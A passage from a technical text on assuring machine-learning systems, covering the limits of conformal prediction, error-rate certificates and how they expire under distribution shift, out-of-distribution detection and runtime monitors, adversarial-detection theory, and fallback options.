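*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows how much coverage depends on the calibration set. The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. With nine patients in the set, there is a 7% chance that the true coverage is below 60%. With 999, it is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 80%. A developer who wants a stated confidence level, as with the binomial bound, can aim for slightly higher coverage than necessary.

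Coverage also does not limit the error rate of a system that answers only when the prediction set contains a single label. Suppose 80% of inputs get large sets that always contain the right label, and 20% get a single label that is right half the time. Coverage is then 90%, but half of the system's answers are wrong.

### Averages, groups and individuals

Average coverage, like an average error rate, can hide a group for which the predictions do badly. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose predictions have 95% coverage over all patients but 0% for those under 25. If patients under 25 make up 4% of the total, 99% coverage for everyone else is enough to bring the average to 95%.

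The developer can prevent this for groups named in advance by calibrating each one separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Suppose the three patients with the largest errors, 8, 11 and 15, are the only ones under 25. Calibrating on the other six gives older patients a range of plus or minus 6 instead of 11. For the young patients, 80% coverage requires the fourth smallest error, but there are only three, so their range is infinite until the developer adds a fourth young patient, a shortage of data that was not visible with a single threshold.

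No method can guarantee 95% coverage for people exactly like a given patient without assumptions about the population, though patients might reasonably want this. Barber and colleagues explain why, building on proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. The result applies when features vary continuously, so that no exact combination repeats.

Let x be any patient description and y any outcome, however absurd. Suppose a second population is identical to the real one except that one person in a million fits x exactly and always has outcome y. To meet its guarantee there, the method must include y in its range for x at least 95% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 people has at most a 0.1% chance of containing such a person, so samples from the two populations nearly always look the same. The method must therefore include y at least 94.9% of the time in the real population too, and making such people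 rarer raises this bound to 95%. Since y could be any number, the range must include every number with at least 95% probability, so the range's expected length is infinite.

This happens in every population with continuous features, even very well-behaved ones, because the method has to allow for an atypical person at any input. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input. The proof no longer applies if we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as that assumption.

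A compromise would be to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without naming the groups. An easy way to meet this requirement is to use ranges that miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5/10, or 5%. But the ranges become very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

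### Overlapping and learned groups

Useful guarantees become possible again when the developer restricts which groups they must hold for. Barber and colleagues allow the groups to overlap, calculate a threshold for each group that is common enough, and give each input the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes would get the widest of the ranges for women, people over 65 and people with diabetes.

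How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups. If this dimension is small compared with the number of calibration examples in the smallest group, the ranges are nearly as narrow as the approach could make them with full knowledge of the population. If it exceeds roughly twice the number of examples, the guarantee is again no better than demanding 99.5% on average. For groups made up of all inputs within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is one more than the number of input values, so it is 7 for the six parameters of the landing cone and over 150,000 for the raw pixels of an ImageNet photograph.

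More recent methods adjust the threshold to an input's group memberships without always taking the largest one. In a simulation with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that two such methods gave accurate coverage in each group, while ordinary split conformal prediction did worse. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested a method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès on forecasts for Alzheimer's patients. The method restored coverage in the subgroups, but in rare clinical ones its ranges were 1.68 times as wide as with a single threshold. The paper's own method achieved the same coverage in those rare subgroups with ranges up to about 35% narrower.

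A developer can also guarantee a weighted average of the groups' coverage rates, choosing the weights so that a rare group can count as much as a common one. In *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026), the guaranteed average falls short of the target by at most the largest ratio of a group's weight to its number of calibration examples. If ten groups have equal weight and the smallest has five calibration examples, the shortfall is at most 0.1/5, or 2 percentage points. A single group can still have poor coverage if higher coverage in the others keeps the average up.

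For cases where the developer does not know the groups or may not record them, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) replace predefined groups with random groupings in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*. They prove the usual guarantee on average coverage. Differences between subgroups also shrank in their experiments, but this is not guaranteed.

### Controlling other losses

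Missing the right answer is only one kind of loss. A program that outlines tumours, for example, may miss part of one. Conformal risk control, as Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) describe it in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, keeps the expected loss below a chosen level α. The loss must have an upper limit B and must never rise as the developer makes a setting more cautious, such as drawing a wider outline. The developer picks the least cautious setting at which

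(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on the calibration examples. The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the next example. If the loss is the share of the tumour that the outline misses, then B is 1. With 99 scans and a target of 5%, the 99 losses may add up to at most 4, an average of 4.04%.

Selective risk does not meet the second condition, because it can rise with the threshold, as in the earlier example of ten predictions. The method can instead limit wrong answers as a share of all inputs, a share that never rises with the threshold. But as in PQ learning, that share can be low while the error rate among the answers is high.

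Salem and colleagues call their procedure conformal risk control, which can suggest that it limits the error rate on average. But they calculate Clopper–Pearson bounds, which limit the error rate with a stated confidence.

### When the data cannot produce a certificate

A system can be good enough and still fail to get a certificate. With 29 answers and a true error rate of 5%, the chance of no errors is only 23%, so more than three-quarters of attempts to certify a rate below 10% would fail. Priye and colleagues call the chance of success availability and show how to calculate it before collecting any labels. First find e*, the largest number of errors that still passes:

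F(e*; n, α) ≤ δ/J

Here α is the permitted error rate and J is the number of groups. If the true error rate is r, the availability is F(e*; n, r).

For a precision of 90%, meaning that at least 90% of answers are right, 95% confidence across all groups and an availability of 80%, the requirements are:

| Groups | True error rate | Answered examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
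| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

A test with 179 answers allows up to 11 errors, and a system with a 5% error rate makes about 9 on average. Certifying 500 groups instead of one slightly more than triples the number of answers needed per group, but the total rises to 300,000. A narrow margin requires far more data. When the true error rate is 9%, the test has to distinguish it from 10%, and fifty groups together need about 670,000 answered examples. Improving the model can therefore be cheaper than labelling more data.

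Priye and colleagues measured the effect on four systems. Each pair of figures below gives the share of inputs that the system could answer under a certificate, first with a single group and then with the finest grouping.

| Task | Finest grouping | 70% precision | 80% precision | 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by a language model | 4 groups | 100%, 84% | 79%, 41% | 17%, 9% |
| Blocking toxic comments | 5 groups | 100%, 100% | 100%, 91% | 97%, 85% |
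| Classifying skin lesions | 7 groups | 100%, 81% | 100%, 72% | 52%, 46% |
| Recommending films | 18 groups | 100%, 86% | 65%, 47% | 32%, 4% |

Finer groups can also raise the share. At 80% precision, splitting the film recommendations into two groups raised it from 65% to 79%, because the easier group no longer needed a threshold strict enough for both.

### Merging groups

If groups are too small to certify, the developer can merge them. Suppose two groups each have 100 answers and a true error rate of 5%. Each has a 44% chance of being certified. Merged, they have an 80% chance, but the certificate then covers only their average error rate, so it would not show whether one group's rate was much higher than the other's.

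When there are many groups, the developer has to decide which ones to merge. Priye and colleagues' planner sorts the groups by estimated reliability and cuts the list into as many units as the developer wants to report on. Each unit's score is its share of traffic times its availability, which is its chance of getting a certificate, so a unit with 10% of traffic and 60% availability scores 6 points. An exact search finds the cuts with the highest total score.

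They compared this with a baseline that cuts the same list into units with about equal numbers of examples, and with another that shuffles the list first. The gains are in percentage points of traffic answered under a certificate, averaged over simulated configurations.

| Planner | Baseline | Mean gain | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true rates | Equal units | 15.7 | 1,366 | 446 | 33 |
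| Uses estimated rates | Equal units | 0.5 | 581 | 832 | 432 |
| Chooses on held-out data | Equal units | 6.0 | 744 | 375 | 221 |
| Chooses on held-out data | Shuffled | 2.1 | 548 | 359 | 433 |

Planning from estimated error rates loses most of the benefit because the search favours groupings whose error rates look low by chance. With 500 groups, the planner that used estimates directly did 6.6 points worse than the baseline. The held-out version builds eight candidate groupings from half of the planning data and uses the other half to choose among them. It keeps the certification data separate, so the certificate remains valid even if a poor plan reduces the number of answers.

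Most of the improvement comes from this separation. In a controlled comparison, choosing on held-out data added 4.8 points, while adding the three designed groupings to five random ones added 0.3. The estimated order of reliability usually did worse than a random order.

The results on trained models are similarly mixed. For classifiers that sort users' requests by intent, the held-out planner beat the equal-units baseline in 59 of 60 comparisons. Its average gain for each dataset and type of model ranged from half a point to 21 points. But in a further test on toxic comments, it certified 72% of the traffic, compared with 88% when it could choose only among random groupings. None of the planners helps much if the model's confidence scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

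Priye and colleagues found a simpler improvement, which is to divide the permitted 5% failure probability unequally among the groups. A group with plenty of data may pass even with a tiny share, which leaves more for a borderline group. The overall guarantee holds as long as the developer fixes the shares in advance and they add up to no more than 5%. The best division would gain 3.8 points on average over equal shares, and one based on estimates gained 1.1.

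Merging by reliability can also produce units that mean nothing to users, such as alarm settings combined with restaurant bookings. When Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within each of one dataset's 18 scenarios, the certified share of traffic fell by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six scenarios had any certified answers. They still advise keeping groups separate when the law or fairness requires it.

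### Retreating to a coarser group

Salem and colleagues keep the small groups and use a broader certificate only where a narrow one fails. They tested this on 1,172 science questions, sorted into easy, medium and hard by the model's own uncertainty. The system first applies the threshold for the question's group. If that group has no certificate, or the model is too uncertain to meet the group's threshold, the system tries the threshold for all questions, and abstains if that fails too.

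The broader threshold applies only to questions that the narrow thresholds left unanswered, which are harder than average, so Salem and colleagues calibrate it separately on those questions. Their default method reuses the same data at both levels, so its guarantee holds only up to a measured error, usually below 1% but 34% in the worst case. A strictly valid version uses separate data for each level, which lowers the answer rate by up to 5.5 points.

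For the model Qwen3-4B, the answer rate fell from 84.9% with a single threshold to 47.8%, and the error rate among answers fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. None of 500 trials exceeded the 10% limit, compared with 11% of trials for the single threshold. Salem and colleagues attribute that 11% to the small calibration set, but a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. A more likely cause is that they tried 100 thresholds and chose the most lenient one that passed, without correcting for the number of attempts. Each trial also split the same questions in two, so when the calibration half had fewer errors than average, the test half had more.

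Falling back on a broader certificate weakens the guarantee for the small group. A certificate for merged groups or for the leftover questions covers only the average error rate across all the questions in it. A user whose question falls under such a certificate therefore cannot infer from it the error rate on questions of that type.

### How certificates expire

All of these certificates assume that inputs after deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration data. If only the mix of groups changes, setting a separate threshold for each group can preserve the guarantee. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials with a single threshold, but in none with a threshold for each group, because the questions within each group had not changed.

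Priye and colleagues tested how a change in class frequencies affects a classifier of requests to a virtual assistant. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the classifier's categories, made up 6.25% of the original data. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target. When they knew the new frequencies, they could resample the calibration data to match, which raised precision to 93.5% but left the system answering only 45.5% of requests. Resampling from 6.25% to 30% also leaves only 21% of the calibration data, because it keeps every out-of-scope example but only about one in six of the others. When the researchers had to estimate the new frequencies, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was only 86.7%.

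Resampling cannot help if the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed, as when a company revises its refund policy. To simulate this, Priye and colleagues turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system then answered only about half the requests. At 10%, it could not certify any answers.

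Seemingly minor changes can have the same effect. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, the error rate under the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. A prompt in formal language did not cause this problem. Recalibrating for the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share of questions answered from 67% to 36%. On a new set of questions, 25 new labels were too few to certify anything, since the minimum is 29. Llama 3.1 8B could answer 28% of the questions with 50 labels and 70% with 500.

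Conformal prediction is also unreliable when conditions change. In Lawal and colleagues' tests on seven engineering datasets, conformal methods gave ranges that captured the true value for at least 94.6% of test points under familiar conditions. Under severe shift, the methods that always gave a range captured the true value for an average of only 40% to 75% of points.

Developers therefore have to recertify during service, and they may learn too late that they need to. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and looked for change. When they altered the correct answers at a severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

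## Detecting inputs outside the assured region

A system in service has to detect inputs from outside its assured region. It does this with a *monitor*, a component that accepts or rejects inputs or outputs while the system is running. If measurable conditions define the region's boundary, as with the landing cone, the monitor can compare sensor readings with the stated limits. But no sensor measures whether an image contains an unfamiliar object, so in such cases the monitor computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. Most of these scores are designed to separate inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't, which at best approximates the boundary of the assured region.

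### Five detection scores

A classifier turns an input x into a list of numbers called features, written h(x). Its last layer turns the features into one raw score for each class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. Four of the common detection scores use the logits or the features, while generative likelihood needs a separate model.

| Score | Formula | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | max exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j) | Low |
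| Energy score | log Σ exp(z_j) | Low |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c) | High |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖ | High |
| Generative likelihood | log p(x) | Low |

A classifier's confidence in its answer is its top softmax probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 2, −6 and −7. The energy score is about 10 for the first set and 2 for the second, so it helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they tend to produce low logits for every class.

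In the Mahalanobis formula, μ_c is the average of the training features for class c, and the minimum selects the closest class. The matrix S describes how much the features vary, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that usually varies little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the class average in only the first feature has a squared distance of 25, while an input 5 units away in only the second has a squared distance of 0.25.

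Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the input is from its k-th closest training example. It assumes nothing about the shape of each class's cluster, but the system has to store every training example's features. Generative likelihood is a trained model's estimate of how probable the input is under the training distribution.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen outside input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen inside one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three inside inputs have top probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outside inputs have 0.7 and 0.3. The outside input has the lower, more suspicious score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

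AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor in service uses only one. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of inside inputs that the monitor rejects when its threshold catches 95% of outside inputs. This rate can be high even when the AUROC looks good. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a false alarm rate of 25%. A rate of 5% requires an AUROC of 0.99.

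Even a 5% false alarm rate is high when outside inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are outside. The monitor catches 95 of them but also rejects 495 of the 9,900 inside inputs, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. If outside inputs are ten times rarer, only 2% are correct. AUROC and the false alarm rate don't show this, because neither depends on how common outside inputs are.

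The monitor in this example is still useful. Of the 9,410 inputs it accepts, only 5 are outside the assured region, so it cuts the share of such inputs from 1% to 0.05%. But most of its alarms are false, and the people who have to respond to them may start ignoring them. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

### The case against detection scores

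Li, Lu and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (July 2025) that no adjustment to these scores will make them reliable. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate the two. Its training does not reward features that separate both from aeroplanes, so it can represent an aeroplane with the features of a typical cat.

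They demonstrated this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified those three with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues estimated how well any detector could do with a network's features by training an "oracle" on features from both inside and outside images, which a real detector would not have. On four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not fully separate the harder outside images from the inside ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is slightly too strong because their oracle is a linear classifier and a more flexible one might do better.

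Even when the features differ, a detector can't identify which differences matter. When the researchers used outside images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of outside images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right directions without knowing what the outside inputs will be.

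Confidence scores can fail to separate inside inputs from outside ones, because a classifier can have low confidence on a familiar input and high confidence on an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have a valid label, so low confidence is appropriate for them. The scores separated these photographs from outside images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On outside images of striped textures, the scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of inside images also accepted more than 60% of outside images on average.

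Li and colleagues then tested the repairs that other researchers have proposed:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine feature and confidence scores | Helped some networks on texture images, with no consistent gain elsewhere |
| Train the network to be unsure about sample outliers | Detected most new classes better, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10% |
| Measure disagreement among models that fit the data | Detection got worse with more training data, because the models came to agree |
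| Add an "anything else" class | Worked only on outside inputs similar to the examples used in training |
| Use larger networks and more data | Helped slowly, and the oracle still had an error of over 5% with the largest network |
| Use a generative model | Better models of the inside data were often worse detectors |

The researchers tested the extra class by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

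The result for generative models is surprising, but a model can describe the inside data exactly and still not be the best detector. Suppose each input is a single number, with inside inputs following a normal curve centred on 0 and outside inputs following one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact inside model gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be an outside input. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the inside data far to the left of 0 gives larger numbers higher outlier scores and reaches 0.92, the best possible. The best score is the ratio of an input's probability under the outside distribution to its probability under the inside one, and inside data can be used to estimate only the second of these.

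### What a detector can learn from inside examples

The experiments leave open whether a better detector would succeed. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out when detection is possible in principle. Their learner receives only examples from the inside distribution, whereas a PQ learner also receives unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Their learner is also given the set of possible pairs of inside and outside distributions, but not which pair applies.

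Assuming that the inside and outside regions don't overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Suppose that 1,000 inside examples lie between 0 and 1. The inside region could be the whole interval, or just those 1,000 points, with everything between them outside. Further assumptions can make detection learnable. It is learnable in the strong sense if one number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every possible pair of inside and outside regions, and in the weak sense if some finite number is always enough but depends on the pair.

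| Assumption, besides no overlap | Weakly learnable | Strongly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width between the regions | Yes | If the inside region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how sharply the inside or outside density changes | Yes | If the inside region has a known maximum size |
| A convex inside region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| A convex inside region and a continuous inside distribution | Yes | No |

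Garov and Chaudhuri describe a cautious general procedure, which rejects an input if it would be outside under any of the possible pairs that fit the examples. If the regions are at least a distance τ apart, the procedure accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. This is nearest-neighbour detection, so that method has a sound justification when there is such a gap.

It is difficult to establish that a gap separates the features of inputs inside the assured region from those of inputs outside it. Examples from inside the region cannot show this on their own, and in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, there was evidently no gap between the features of cats and dogs. Nearly every input inside the region must also have a training example within τ of it, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

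### A contaminated benchmark

A faulty test can also lead researchers to misjudge a detector. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The "outside" documents were memos, which the network had trained on, so the benchmark penalized the detector for correctly rating them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

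The faulty split apparently came from Balachandran's own earlier audit. To find similar faults elsewhere, he compared detectors with a classifier given the labels. A benchmark is suspect if the classifier separates the outside class almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) while the best detector stays below 0.65. This test flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated settings and 1 of 32 clean ones. Among 24 standard pairs of image datasets, it flagged only one, which was hard rather than contaminated. Standard image benchmarks therefore seem free of this fault, but they have had others. Balachandran cites a 2023 study that found objects from the inside classes in more than half the images in some popular "outside" sets.

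His corrected results partly support the critique. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a topic left out of training, the classifier with labels scored 0.88, while the detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.999 on an easier task, distinguishing photographs of house numbers from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Detection scores can work very well on inputs that are obviously different, but a developer cannot rely on them near the boundary.

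### Predicting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues argued in 2022 that a monitor should predict the model's errors, whether or not the input is familiar. To test how well detecting unfamiliar inputs would work instead, they simulated a perfect detector, using 27 outside datasets and two types of network. When the outside images came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It missed more when the outside images were altered or adversarial versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many altered images that the model had classified correctly.

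These figures overstate how useful a perfect detector would be, because outside images are far more common in such tests than they would usually be in service. Suppose a model is 94% accurate on familiar inputs, and 100 of its 10,000 inputs come from new classes. It makes 594 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on new ones, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only 14% of the errors.

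Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the target is errors or unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, one of which encloses the training features in boxes and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. This monitor caught the most errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They also found that leaving out the training examples that the model gets wrong raised the share of errors caught by a simple version of this monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

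Using confidence to predict errors answers part of the critique. An ambiguous photograph is a good reason for caution even if it is familiar, so low confidence is the right signal. One of the failures that Li and colleagues report may not be a failure. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was as confident on a second dataset as on the one it was trained on, so its confidence did not distinguish the two datasets. But both use the same three labels, and the model may well have been right on most of the new pairs.

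Classifying a dog as a cat is both an error and a sign of an unfamiliar input. If the network computes the same features for both animals, a monitor that relies on those features still cannot detect the misclassification.

### Three monitors in series

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor together on their runway detector. Each image passes through them in order:

1. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone.
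2. The familiarity monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
3. The error monitor runs after the model. It compares the model's last-layer values for each runway it has detected with boxes drawn around the values from correct detections in training.

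The team used three measures, each a share of all images:

- **Safety gain:** the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost:** the model is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, which was 0.202 on the 2,212 unaltered test images. The last two columns below are calculated from the team's figures.

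| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 19.9% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 18.1% |
| Domain and familiarity | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 35% | 19.5% |
| Domain and error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 28% | 17.6% |
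| Familiarity and error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, residual hazard fell by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But together the three reject 41% of images, and rejecting 41% at random would have cut residual hazard to 0.120. The system is still wrong on 17.7% of the images it answers.

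The error monitor's rejections were the most accurate. The model was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with about 22% for each of the other two, barely above the 20% expected from random rejection. Adding the familiarity monitor to the other two raised the availability cost from 0.203 to 0.311 without improving the error rate on accepted images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

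The results were very different when the team added blur, fog, noise or brightness to the images. The domain monitor cannot detect such changes, so the team tested only the other two. Here are five of the 15 corruptions:

| Corruption | Model's error rate | Familiarity monitor: rejected | Familiarity monitor: residual hazard | Error monitor: rejected | Error monitor: residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
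| Mild defocus blur | 24.6% | 34% | 0.173 | 14% | 0.192 |
| Moderate defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 0 | 21% | 0.327 |
| Moderate frosted blur | 38.6% | 19% | 0.327 | 17% | 0.326 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 95% | 0.012 | 17% | 0.213 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0 | 13% | 0.769 |

Most of these corruptions directly change what the familiarity monitor measures. For example, blur removes edges and noise adds them. The monitor reached a residual hazard of zero by rejecting every image, and it rejected 95% of the images with heavy fog even though the model was right on about 70% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such conditions are rare. The monitor missed most of the errors caused by moderate frosted blur, which evidently left the four properties mostly within their usual ranges.

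The error monitor did badly because it relies on the model's own internal values, which the corruption also distorts. On images with heavy noise, it was worse than random, rejecting 46% of the images the model got right but only 6% of those it got wrong. This is probably because the monitor checks only the runways the model has detected, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the model miss the runway completely.

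### Checking for the right features

A monitor could instead check for positive signs that the model has found what it needs. Valentin and colleagues built one in May 2026 for a vision transformer that locates the four corners of a runway. The transformer divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The researchers approximated each patch's description using at most eight simpler features from a dictionary of 512.

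They then separated features of the scene's content from features of the image's style. Their images showed similar approaches in different visual styles and came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They classed a feature as content if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and as style if its frequency varied more than the median. The content features they inspected responded to things like runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon. Content features accounted for about 82% of the model's reliance on features, measured by combining each feature's weight with how often and how strongly it appears. But the share was almost the same, 80%, for a less accurate model trained from scratch, so a high share does not mean that a model is accurate.

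The monitor estimates the probability that the image contains enough of the right features:

P(accept) = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j)

Here a_j is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive, so features can only count in favour of accepting the image. Suppose b is −2, runway edges have a weight of 1.5 and threshold markings have a weight of 2.5. The probability is 12% with neither feature, 38% with edges alone and 88% with both.

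A penalty on the weights left 34 of the 512 features in use, 78% of them content features. With these, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. If its scores followed normal curves of equal width, its false alarm rate would be about 20% at 95% detection.

The test was also easier than the one in the three-monitor experiment. The monitor had to reject crops with all four runway corners out of frame, so the AUROC measures how well it detects a missing runway rather than a misplaced corner. This result is still useful because the design assumes that an earlier component has found the runway and cropped the image around it, and that component can fail. The monitor can also report which features were missing, which a distance score cannot. Valentin and colleagues warn that if all four sources share an incidental feature, such as clear skies, their method will treat it as content.

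### When an attacker chooses the inputs

None of these tests used inputs designed to fool the monitor. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting such inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly, although many researchers had hoped it would be.

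A detector here means the model together with all its monitors. It is robust at distance ε for an input if it classifies the original correctly and, for every changed version within ε, either gives the right answer or rejects. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input, and if it gives an answer, use that answer.
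2. If it rejects, search for any input within ε/2 that it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds if the attacker has moved the input by no more than ε/2, because the original is then within the search radius and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer for it must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

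Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input with a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepted an input changed by at most ε and gave the wrong answer. The classifier would then give the same wrong answer at every point within ε/2 of the changed input, including the point halfway back to the original. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is always right, so the detector cannot make this error.

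For a deep network, the search takes far too much computation to be practical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computation, limits robust classifiers. An impressive detector therefore implies an equally impressive classifier, so developers can check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible by comparing the implied classifier with the best known ones. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One claimed 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 2.9, measured across the whole image. That implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, rather than attackers who adapt to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

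Proven guarantees fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier considered kept 39% accuracy against changes of 4/255 per pixel value, and a certified detector kept 37% at 8/255. The theorem does not rule out better detectors, and it does not cover attacks such as stickers, whose size cannot be measured with the kind of distance the theorem requires.

The theorem implies that the monitors in a *wrapper* (everything around the model that decides whether its output is used) cannot make up for a fragile model. The option to reject inputs at most doubles the size of the change the system can withstand. Adding more monitors doesn't raise this limit, because together they count as one detector in the theorem. The base-rate calculation doesn't apply under attack, since an attacker can send as many inputs from outside the assured region as they like. Under the definition of robustness, every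 rejection of a changed input counts as a success, so a wrapper that meets the definition may still let an attacker trigger the fallback at will. The fallback therefore has to be safe even when it is used often.

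## Choosing what the system does instead

A *fallback* is what a system does instead of its normal action when an input is outside the assured region. Even withholding an answer or stopping has consequences, though developers sometimes treat a fallback as doing nothing. If a chatbot withholds an answer about a drug dose, the patient still has to decide whether to take the pill. A car that stops at a junction becomes an obstacle. The fallback therefore needs its own evidence, gathered under the conditions in which the system will use it.

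### Six kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | A user who can wait or ask elsewhere | The user acts anyway, with less information |
| Give a partial answer and say what is missing | Parts that developers can assure separately | The user overlooks the gap |
| Hand over to a person | Someone competent who is free in time | Queues, slow reactions or a lost connection |
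| Switch to a simpler verified controller | Such a controller, and a switch that acts early enough | Both controllers rely on the same faulty sensor |
| Reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop | A safe place or state within reach | The stopped system endangers or blocks others |
| Allow only reversible actions | A way to undo each action before it does harm | Effects spread beyond what anyone can undo |

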